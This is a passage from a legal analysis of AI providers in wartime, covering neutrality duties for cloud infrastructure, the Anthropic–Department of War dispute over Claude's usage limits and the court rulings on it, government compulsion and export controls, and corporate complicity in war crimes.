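Microsoft's help to Ukraine lies between these two situations. The company warned Ukrainian officials about Russian malware, and the US government endorsed this help and, according to Tang, coordinated it. Tang concludes that the United States probably breached neutrality by endorsing the help, though it might have a justification. Endorsement alone doesn't support that conclusion, because an official who praises a company has supplied nothing, and Article 7 would mean little if praise turned a private service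 into a public one. Coordination is a stronger ground if American officials chose what information to pass on. Amazon's transfer of Ukrainian government data to its cloud is easier to defend, because keeping a state's records safe is closer to civil administration than to fighting.

### When a belligerent misuses neutral computers

The first edition of the Tallinn Manual, in its chapter *Neutrality* (2013), counts public and private computing equipment in neutral territory as neutral cyber infrastructure, even if a belligerent or its nationals own it. An American company's data centre in a neutral country is therefore neutral in a war that the United States is fighting. A data centre in a belligerent's territory is not neutral, even if a company from a neutral country owns it.

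The second edition of the Tallinn Manual sets out the main duties in rules 150 to 153. Belligerents may not direct cyber operations against neutral infrastructure or launch hostile ones from neutral territory. A neutral state may not knowingly allow belligerents to launch such operations from its territory or from infrastructure under its exclusive control. If it fails to stop them, rule 153 lets the injured belligerent take the steps necessary to counter them.

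States agree that a neutral must act against misuse it knows about, but disagree about how hard it must look for it. Austria extends the duty to misuse the state should have known about, but warns that constant monitoring could violate human rights. Switzerland emphasises keeping belligerents off its military networks, which it can control, and points out that a state cannot close the internet to particular traffic as it can close its airspace to particular aircraft. A complaint from the injured side may therefore matter a good deal, because a neutral state that has been told which building and account are involved can no longer claim not to know.

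According to CCDCOE, the steps under rule 153 may include force but must comply with the UN Charter. Tang takes a stricter view. Before 1945 a belligerent could attack a neutral that broke its duties, but now a breach of neutrality by itself permits only protests, legal claims and countermeasures without force. On either view, B cannot bomb a data centre in H merely because H was slow to close an account. B would need a right of self-defence, and disabling the account remotely would usually be enough.

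The rule also presupposes that the belligerent knows about the misuse. Iranian state television said Iran struck Amazon's Gulf data centres to find out what role they played. If so, Iran had not yet established any misuse to counter. UNIDIR nevertheless warns that armies may face pressure to strike far outside a war zone, because their enemies' cloud services may run across several neutral states.

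Ordinary use of a model probably does not trigger these rules. If A's officers send images from their headquarters to a model in H and then order a strike, they launch the attack from A's territory. But if A's army tells an AI agent running in H to break into B's railway control system and halt troop trains, the hostile operation starts from H's territory, and H must stop it once H knows about it.

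### Does neutrality still bind states?

All of this assumes that the 1907 duties still apply, which lawyers dispute. Under strict neutrality, every state outside an international armed conflict must abstain and be impartial, whoever started it. Under qualified neutrality, a neutral state may discriminate against a clear aggressor. Some lawyers think the old duty has lapsed, so neutrality binds only states that choose it.

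Tang defends the strict view. The drafters of 1907 recognised only belligerents and neutrals. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other but does not regulate military help that falls short of force, so it can coexist with the law of neutrality. Tang also argues that, without the strict rule, governments would judge for themselves who deserves help, and that they judge badly. Tang lists the outside support for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and for the Saudi-led campaign in Yemen among the results.

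Michael Schmitt and the US government are among those who support qualified neutrality. They argue that impartiality makes no sense when one state has plainly attacked another and a veto in the UN Security Council blocks any collective response. According to Cordey and Kohler, William Boothby and Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg accept a much narrower version, limited to wars where the Council has identified the aggressor in a binding decision. They say it is almost impossible to tell who the aggressor is without one, and both sides claimed self-defence in the Falklands War of 1982 and the Iran–Iraq War. This version would not help Ukraine, because Russia can veto any such decision. A closer precedent is from 1935, when 52 states stopped selling arms to Italy under League of Nations sanctions.

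Dietrich Schindler argued that neutrality had become purely optional and that no state since 1945 had considered itself bound by the law of neutrality. In his view, states may help the victim of an armed attack by any means, because the UN Charter allows collective self-defence, but may not help the aggressor. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro conclude that arming Ukraine breaches no duty of neutrality. Schindler's claim about state practice is too strong, because Tang notes that India and Iran supported applying neutrality law during the Gulf War. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court also treated Germany as neutral in the Iraq War, and found that letting American and British forces fly over the country and transport weapons raised serious concerns under Article 5.

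State practice over Ukraine is divided. Many Western governments sent weapons, but according to Raphaël van Steenberghe they gave no clear legal argument beyond helping Ukraine defend itself. Austria, Ireland and Malta opposed the invasion but cited their neutrality and abstained when the European Union voted to pay for lethal aid. Joanna Jarose finds that only a fraction of states, mostly Western, adopted qualified neutrality, while Africa, Central America and most of Asia stayed strictly neutral.

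The optional view explains this mixture best, since it allows some states to send arms and others to abstain. But one war is weak evidence for a new rule, especially as the governments that sent arms did not say they were relying on one. The views also differ less over Ukraine than they seem to. Tang accepts that states are probably allowed to give proportionate help, as a collective countermeasure, to the victim of a violation of the most fundamental rules of international law, and suggests that this could justify help to Ukraine. The choice of view matters more when both sides have a plausible claim to be the victim.

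### N, H and a provider that serves only one side

The table applies the three views to P's home state, N, and to H, the state that hosts the machines. The last column applies if neither state has chosen to be neutral.

| Conduct | Strict neutrality | Qualified neutrality | Neutrality optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| N lets P sell model access to A's army | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| N's government buys P's targeting tools for A | Breach | Allowed if A is clearly the victim | Allowed if A is the victim |
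| N licenses sales to A but refuses B because of the war | Breach | Allowed if A is clearly the victim | Allowed if A is the victim |
| H hosts a shared cloud region that A's army also uses | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| H hosts a hall reserved for A's army | Probably a breach | Probably allowed if A is clearly the victim | Allowed if A is the victim |

The entry for the reserved hall under qualified neutrality is the least certain, because most of the debate has concerned gifts of weapons. Letting a belligerent operate from neutral territory is a bigger step, since it gives the enemy a reason to attack there.

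If model access counts as a supply, P can decide by itself to serve A and refuse B without either P or N breaching neutrality on any of the three views. P has no duty of impartiality, because neutrality law binds states. N has taken no measure that it would have to apply evenly. The 1907 rules also allowed arms makers to choose their customers.

The answer changes if N is behind the refusal. If N's trade minister tells P's chief executive to close B's accounts, for example, that is a restriction by N even though it appears in no regulation, and on the strict view N must impose it on A as well. The answer also changes if P sells satellite internet and the broad reading of Article 9 is correct. Strict neutrality would then require N to make P treat the two armies alike, which N could do by having P either open the service to B or close it to A.

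Italy and the Netherlands both hold that a neutral state may not give one belligerent access to its computer systems and deny it to the other. If H's government runs a national supercomputing centre and rents time on it to A's army, it must offer time to B's army too or exclude both. Whether H must also make a private cloud company treat both sides equally again depends on whether the company's service is more like carrying messages over a cable or selling goods in a shop.

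N might prefer to end the arguments by forbidding its AI companies to serve any army at war. This would satisfy Article 9 because the ban applies equally to both sides. But if B runs its own model while A depends on P, the ban hurts only A. A could call the ban partisan, as Germany might have called the American radio rules of 1914, but its case would be weak unless N had designed the ban to hurt A.

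## Government power over a provider's terms of use

Under the law of neutrality, provider P may serve one army and refuse another, but governments can take that freedom away. A customer state can insist on its own terms or order P to deliver, and P's home state can forbid a sale or stop a service. The fullest test of these powers so far is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. It began over two restrictions on the use of Claude, and two federal courts reached opposing conclusions within a month.

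### From a contract to an ultimatum

The Department trusted Anthropic before the dispute. According to the Northern District of California, the Department's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's platforms. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

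Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system finds and attacks targets without a human decision, and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more than its user intended. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not be enough.

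On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who was handling the negotiations, kept exchanging drafts by email. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Michael treated this as a demand for the power to approve operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the limits.

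At a meeting on 24 February Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it serve without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He said Anthropic would continue serving the Department for up to six months. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, the day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

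The contract itself gave the government little leverage. It was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least twenty times as much. Most of that loss would have come from other customers, because companies that also sold to the military would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military.

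### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2010, when Congress worried that the worldwide trade in information technology left military networks open to attack. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts on its work. Under either statute, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may review decisions under section 4713, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

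| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
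| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the notice fair? | No, it came too late | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, held that section 3252 covers "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She also found that the Department had decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. Hegseth ordered the designation on Friday 27 February, and Michael's four-page memorandum justifying it is dated Monday 2 March. Department rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it himself while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

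The Department's reasons also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk of hidden faults in a new version. Lin concluded that the government's real aim was to make an example of a critic, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She did not require the Department to keep buying Claude, but it could not order other companies to boycott Anthropic. Its lawyers conceded that no statute allowed such an order.

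In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713. He noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's terms covered an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

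Lin had examined what appears to be the same operation and found much less cause for concern. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with a software supplier, but Anthropic had done nothing to stop it, and Amodei had told the Department he had no objection. The refusals she discussed, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial model. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether the Department had enough support for its conclusion. That is an easier test, because a supplier's question can make an army doubt its tools even if the supplier never intended to interfere.

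The two courts disagree more sharply about free speech, though they reviewed somewhat different acts. Lin also reviewed the President's order and the boycott, which Hegseth had announced in a post accusing Anthropic of "arrogance". The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Department's own supply chain.

The appeals court was also more reluctant to interfere in wartime. In April it had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

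### What it means to manipulate a product

Under section 4713, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "deny" its function. The majority's reading of these two words decided the case. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, quotes the majority's definitions. To manipulate is "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and to deny is "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, and the majority described the test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains limits into the model, and denies a function when the model then declines a task.

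Anthropic had a strong factual defence, because it cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the Department has installed it on its own systems, and the Department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone may use it. But the majority's main reasons do not depend on Anthropic having remote access. Anthropic trains its restrictions into the model before delivery, and an army loses the tool mid-battle whether the maker switches it off or has trained it to refuse. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

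The majority's point about trained restrictions counters the argument about remote control, but it applies to every AI company. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood apart because it insisted on the two limits, and in Claude Gov, the version built for national security users, those limits existed only in the contract. The majority's point therefore fits Claude in general better than it fits this dispute.

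Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, read the statute as aimed at "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that under the majority's definition a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce terms the Department thinks too restrictive. Suppose a company sells the Department a licence for 100 users and its software locks out the 101st. The company has skilfully controlled the product and declined to allow a function. Section 4713's other conditions would probably prevent an exclusion over something so small, but the software would still meet the majority's definition of a risk.

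Henderson's reading seems better than the majority's because it gives effect to the statute's references to sabotage and malicious functions. If any skilful control of a product were enough, Congress would have had little need to mention them. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words describe other threats. The majority does have some support in the text, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary" and attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list.

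On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses the panel's ruling, the Department may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

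### Commanders and suppliers

The military argues that it should not have to depend on a company's permission in combat. An officer facing incoming missiles may have a minute or two to respond and cannot telephone a company first. Even a limit that nobody enforces complicates planning, since planners must prepare for the tool to refuse or its maker to object. The limits are also hard to apply. If a person picks a group of vehicles and a drone decides which one to hit, the company may see autonomous warfare where the officer sees an ordinary attack. Voters can also remove a government that fights badly or unlawfully, but not a company's directors. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier becoming essential to a mission while keeping control over lawful uses. Thayer,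 of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the Department in the D.C. Circuit.

Suppliers can reply that they know how their products fail. A missile maker that has tested a guidance system only in daylight should tell the army not to rely on it at night, and the army should not treat the warning as disloyalty. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare is mostly about reliability, so better test results could overcome it. Its objection to mass surveillance is partly a moral and political judgement that no test could settle, but companies make such judgements whenever they choose their customers. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said the Department had many to choose from. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so people with military experience do not all share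 the Department's view.

If other suppliers are available, the Department can buy from one of them, and Anthropic can keep its limits and lose the sale. The military's argument therefore justifies excluding Anthropic from the Department's systems, but not telling airlines or banks with military contracts to stop using Claude for their own work. The argument would be much stronger if only one company could supply the tool, because that company's refusal would then determine what the army can do, and a government would have more reason to use compulsory powers.

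The phrase "any lawful use" also leaves open whose interpretation of the law applies. IHL has no general ban on autonomous weapons, so the clause would permit them wherever an army could use them within the rules. Governments disagree about what those rules allow, such as whether an army may attack an enemy's oil exports. A provider that accepts the clause without limits in practice accepts its customer's interpretation, because the customer chooses the targets and no court is likely to rule on them in time.

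### What other AI companies accepted

Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements in 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling. In February of that year, Google had dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. By the time of the ultimatum, the press had reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

OpenAI announced its agreement hours after the government broke with Anthropic. The published terms allow the Department to use its models for all lawful purposes. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's limits, this restriction repeats rules that already bind the Department. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the restriction. In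 an internal memorandum, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law but had no technical control over the Department's copy of its model. OpenAI accepted the Department's legal standard but runs and updates the checks around its model itself. If manipulating a product means skilfully controlling it, OpenAI's arrangement fits the definition better than a clause in Anthropic's contract, which is a problem for the D.C. Circuit majority's reasoning. The Department evidently cared more about whether the supplier claimed a right to refuse lawful orders than about who controls the software.

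Employees did not always agree with their companies. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities.

### Orders to produce

Excluding a supplier punishes it for refusing but doesn't give the army the product. To get the product, a government needs the power to compel the supplier. In the United States that power comes mainly from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders, and wilful refusal is a crime. President Trump used the Act in 2020 to obtain ventilators, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of the most powerful AI models report on their work.

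Nobody has tested whether the Defense Production Act could force a company to drop its terms of use. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may normally reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of its regular terms, and that it has never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could reply that Anthropic had already negotiated special terms for the Pentagon, so those terms were not regular. It could add that the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order it could normally reject.

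Much would depend on what the order required. The two disputed limits on Claude Gov were only written terms, so the government could have asked Anthropic to supply the same model without them, and no engineer would have had to change anything. An order to retrain Claude until it stopped declining certain tasks would be far more intrusive. It would force Anthropic to make a new product, and Anthropic would probably raise a free speech objection, arguing that it was also being forced to write something it disagreed with.

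A president who acts without a statute has a weaker legal position. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. In his post on 27 February Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month transition, but named no law that would impose them.

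Judge Lin treated Hegseth's threat to use the Act as evidence against him, reasoning that a company cannot be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an army that cannot do without its product. But the threat is hard to reconcile with a fear of deliberate sabotage, because a government that expected Anthropic to poison its software would be unlikely to force the company to deliver more of it.

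Other states' laws go further. In July 2022, five months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred companies from refusing state contracts for its military operations abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. A provider with staff or servers in such a country has little control over how the government uses its models there, regardless of its terms of use.

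### Export controls, sanctions and ordered cut-offs

Governments also stop providers from serving customers they would otherwise accept. Export controls require a licence to export certain goods or technology, or forbid the export. Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, companies or whole countries.

How these rules apply to an AI model depends on where it runs. If P sends A's army a copy of the weights, that is an export, and P's home state, N, can require a licence. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. It abandoned the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. If A's army instead sends prompts to machines in another country, there may be no export. American officials have generally treated renting computing power as a service, which the export rules on goods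 and software do not cover.

Sanctions close much of that gap because they can cover services. In 2024 the US Treasury prohibited Americans from providing anyone in Russia with cloud services for business management, design and manufacturing software. On the strict view of neutrality, a neutral state that imposed such a ban on one belligerent would also have to impose it on the other.

A government can also cut off a service that is already running. In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and restricted the intelligence it shared. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a US government system that distributes commercial satellite images, the imaging company Maxar confirmed. Washington lifted the pause after American and Ukrainian officials met in Saudi Arabia on 11 March.

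Maxar had sold the pictures to the US government, which decided that Ukraine could no longer see them, so the cut-off was an act of the United States rather than a refusal by Maxar. It was not a hostile act against Ukraine, because withdrawing help from a country is not an attack on it. The US government can also restrict what American satellite imaging companies photograph or distribute, because they need its licence to operate their satellites.

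Washington complained that Anthropic, which is outside the chain of command, could take away a tool the military relied on. Ukraine's commanders could make the same complaint about Washington. A provider cannot remove this risk by promising never to suspend the service, because its home government has made no such promise. If the reports of a White House order to limit Starshield in October 2026 are right, Washington has at least twice withdrawn or limited a service that Ukraine relied on.

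### Contracts that forbid suspension

A government can try to use its contract to stop a provider from enforcing its terms of use. In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon to supply its government, including the defence ministry, with cloud computing under a contract called Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting the service, even if Israel's use breaks their ordinary terms. Google has said that Israeli ministries using its commercial cloud agree to follow its terms of service. These statements could both be true if the ministries accept the terms but the contract prevents the companies from suspending or restricting service when the terms are broken. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot check.

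Microsoft was not a party to Nimbus, so it was free to cut off Unit 8200. The unit planned to move to Amazon, which, if the reports about the Nimbus contract are accurate, had promised not to enforce its terms of use.

Such a clause binds a provider only in contract law, so breaking it would not make Amazon's staff lawful targets. It also could not protect the service from the US government, since Amazon, as an American company, would have to obey a sanctions order whatever it had promised a customer.

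A ban on suspension also affects the safety of data centres. A provider with ordinary terms can restore a data centre's protection from attack by permanently closing the army's account, but one that has given up the right to suspend must either persuade the army to leave or break the contract itself. In the meantime, its other customers, including civilians who have no say in the clause, share the danger.

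The US government made a similar demand of Anthropic. Hegseth barred the military's partners from dealing with the company but declared that it would keep serving the Department for up to six months. Anthropic argued in court that it was odd for the Department to rely for half a year on a supplier it considered dangerous enough to exclude. The Department never had to enforce the demand because Anthropic offered to help with the transition.

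### Compulsion and status under the law of war

An order to serve an army does not change a provider's status under IHL. Whether a person participates directly in hostilities depends on what they do, and whether an object is a military objective depends mainly on how an army uses it. Neither depends on consent. If the Defense Production Act obliged a company to lend the Department an engineer, who then sent coordinates to a gun crew, the engineer would be taking a direct part in hostilities, just as a volunteer would. A colleague who kept the servers running under the same order would remain protected. If an army takes over a data centre against its owner's will and runs a targeting system there, the enemy may treat the building as if the owner had agreed.

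This is hard on people who had no choice, but IHL also allows the enemy to attack conscripts who never wanted to fight. A test based on consent would be unworkable too, because an attacker may be able to find out what a building is used for but will rarely know whether its owner freely agreed to that use. And a government could protect its whole arms industry from attack by issuing compulsory orders for everything it already buys.

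If a state drafts a provider's engineers into its armed forces, they become combatants because they now belong to those forces. Like other soldiers, they can lawfully be attacked and have the right to fight.

IHL limits compulsion in occupied territory. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in enemy hands, forbids an occupying power from making people there serve in its forces or do work that would oblige them to take part in military operations. An army that captures a city where P has an office may not make the staff run the army's targeting software. No equivalent rule protects people from their own government, so an American engineer whom the US government compelled to work would have to rely on American law.

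Compulsion does affect attribution, because private conduct that follows a state's instructions counts as the state's own. This hardly affects whether the United States is at war, since its own forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Anthropic's deadline, and that alone made it a party to the conflict. But if the government ordered an AI company's staff to select targets and the resulting strikes broke the law, the United States could not shift responsibility to the company by calling it an independent contractor. Compulsion is riskier for a neutral home state, because if it forces a company to help a foreign army choose targets, that help counts as its own.

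An "any lawful use" clause is not an instruction in this sense, because it limits what the provider may object to without directing it to do anything in particular. But if officers tell the provider's engineers which pictures to analyse and where to send the results, they are giving instructions, and the work counts as the conduct of the officers' state.

### P between two governments

In the example, A's army uses provider P's model on machines in state H, and six of P's engineers work at A's headquarters. Suppose A is losing ground and passes a law requiring every AI company with staff in A to serve its army without restrictions. P refuses to drop its rule that an officer must review each target.

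A can fine P's local office and arrest the engineers, but it cannot run the model if P closes the account, because the weights are in H. If P had installed a copy on A's closed network, A would hardly need the law, because its officers could ignore the rule and P could not stop them. The law would then mainly cancel P's right to sue for breach of contract in A's courts. P's best protection against A's demands is therefore to keep the weights out of A's reach, though this leaves the buildings in H exposed to attack if the army's use makes them military objectives.

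Now suppose that N, P's home state, responds by banning all AI services to A's army. P must close the account to obey N and keep it open to obey A. No rule of IHL determines which order P must follow. P will probably obey the government with more power over it, usually that of the state where its directors live and its assets are. P's staff do not commit a hostile act by closing the account on N's orders unless the closure is part of an operation by B.

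N could instead order P to keep serving A when P wants to stop. P's service would then count as N's own conduct, just as if N had arranged it from the start.

The engineers' status is the same in all of these cases. The two who send coordinates at night may be attacked while they do it, whether they stayed because they believed in A's cause or because A's police had taken their passports. The account manager is protected from attack either way, unless A incorporates all six into its armed forces.

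## When a provider is liable for its customer's conduct

A provider's employees can keep a civilian's full protection from attack and still go to prison for helping a customer commit war crimes. That protection restricts what the enemy may do to them during the fighting, but it does not stop a court from trying them, often years later. An executive who knowingly keeps a service running for a unit that murders prisoners may have committed a very serious crime, but the enemy still may not attack that executive. Conversely, the enemy may attack an engineer while she passes a gun battery's position to the artillery, even though she has committed no war crime. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) also separates protection from liability, stating that company staff must respect IHL "in all cases", whether or not they have lost their protection.

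### Whether knowledge is enough

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, which distributed Zyklon B, a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. The SS had used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. Bruno Tesch, who ran the firm, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, denied knowing this, but the court convicted them and the British hanged them. The court acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician, after hearing legal advice that even a man who knew about the murders would be innocent if he had no influence over the deliveries. Two years later an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted executives of the chemical company IG Farben who sat on the board of a firm that marketed the gas, because the prosecution had not shown that they knew about the murders.

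Zyklon B, like a language model, had ordinary uses, so the sellers' guilt depended on what they knew and whether they could have stopped the supply. Tesch's firm was in much the same position as a munitions factory, whose workers the enemy may not attack directly, but he was still convicted.

Aiding and abetting means helping or encouraging someone else to commit a crime. The other person must commit or attempt the crime, and the helper must contribute to it with a guilty state of mind. The UN tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda required the help to have a substantial effect on the crime. Chatham House's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* (2026) lists looser tests, under which it is enough to raise the risk of the crime or further it in some other way. A model that picks out victims' houses for the unit that kills them meets any of these tests for contribution. A model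 that drafts the unit's leave rosters probably does not have a substantial effect on the killings.

The main dispute is over what the helper must know or intend. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in 1998 that knowledge was enough. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers only people who assist "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime. Chatham House calls this a rather high requirement. National laws are often less demanding. In the United Kingdom, an accomplice must intend to help but can be indifferent to whether the crime happens, and French law covers anyone who knowingly facilitates a crime.

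Suppose a chief executive learns that a police unit uses the company's model to find and kill members of a minority, and renews the contract because it pays well. The executive is an accomplice under a knowledge test but probably not under a strict purpose test, because the executive's aim was to earn money.

The argument for requiring purpose is that almost everyone who supplies a criminal government, including its banks and power companies, knows something about its crimes. In 1949 an American tribunal refused to convict the banker Karl Rasche over loans to SS enterprises that used slave labour, although it found that he knew what the money was for. The argument against is that a purpose test excuses the typical corporate accomplice, who wants the profit and does not care about the victims. The knowledge test seems better if courts also require a substantial contribution, because that requirement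 excludes most ordinary suppliers.

Supplying an army raises a further difficulty, because most of what the army does with its supplies may be lawful. In 2013 the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the head of the Yugoslav army, who had sent weapons and officers to the Bosnian Serb army. The appeal judges found that he had not specifically directed this help towards the army's crimes. If complicity still required such direction, selling a general-purpose model to an army would almost never qualify. But the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the requirement later that year when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, and the Yugoslavia tribunal itself abandoned it in 2014.

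Article 25(3)(d) of the Rome Statute may also close much of the gap between knowledge and purpose. It covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and it is enough that they know the group intends the crime. According to Chatham House, the contributor can be outside the group, but the contribution must be significant. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) says this provision might be "especially effective" against people who facilitate such crimes. Rethinking SLIC's *The Easy Way Out* objects that the Office never explains why. In the draft's main example of assistance, which is close to the work of some AI companies' staff, cyber operators use electronic surveillance to locate people whom a military unit then kills.

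The Office issued its final policy in December 2025, and GMA Network reports that the Office is ready to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". A prosecutor using Article 25(3)(d) would still have to identify a group with a criminal purpose. An army fighting a war is not such a group merely because some of its soldiers commit crimes, but a targeting cell that deliberately bombs families might be.

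### Who can be guilty

The ICC tries only human beings, so it cannot convict a company or an AI system. It also cannot combine what different employees know to establish one person's guilt. If an engineer has seen the model select a refugee camp as a target but never tells the chief executive, the court cannot attribute the engineer's knowledge to the chief executive.

Executives can also be responsible as superiors if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their effective control. This applies to crimes by the company's own engineers, such as knowingly sending the coordinates of a refugee camp to the artillery, but not to crimes by army officers, who do not take orders from the company.

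A provider can be complicit only if someone commits a crime, which complicates cases where an AI system makes a mistake. Chatham House gives the example of an operator with little time to check a list of enemy networks that an AI system has produced. If the system then attacks a civilian network, the operator has probably not committed a war crime under the Rome Statute, having neither intended nor foreseen that result. In that case, the company that supplied the system would not be complicit in a war crime, though it might face a civil claim for a defective product.

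Under customary law, as the Yugoslavia tribunal applied it, a person can commit the crime of attacking civilians through recklessness. If officers know that a model often mistakes ambulances for troop carriers and approve its targets without reading them, a national court applying that standard could convict them. A supplier who knew both facts and kept helping the officers could then be an accomplice.

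### Lafarge, Lundin and Cisco

National courts can often try companies as well as their executives. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge of financing terrorism and breaching European sanctions. Its subsidiary had paid armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a factory in northern Syria running during the civil war. The Financial Express' *French cement maker Lafarge found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* (2026) reports that Lafarge was the first company to stand trial in France for financing terrorism. The court also convicted eight former employees and sentenced the former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, to six years in prison. Christian Herrault, who led the negotiations with Islamic State, received five years, according to *War and business*.

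The main fine was €1.125 million, the maximum for the offence. In the United States, Lafarge pleaded guilty in 2022 over payments of $6 million and paid $778 million in forfeiture and fines, according to Grenada Chronicle. The prison sentences were therefore the harsher part of the French judgment. Lafarge and all eight individuals have appealed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lafarge and former CEO appeal conviction for financing armed groups in Syria* (2026).

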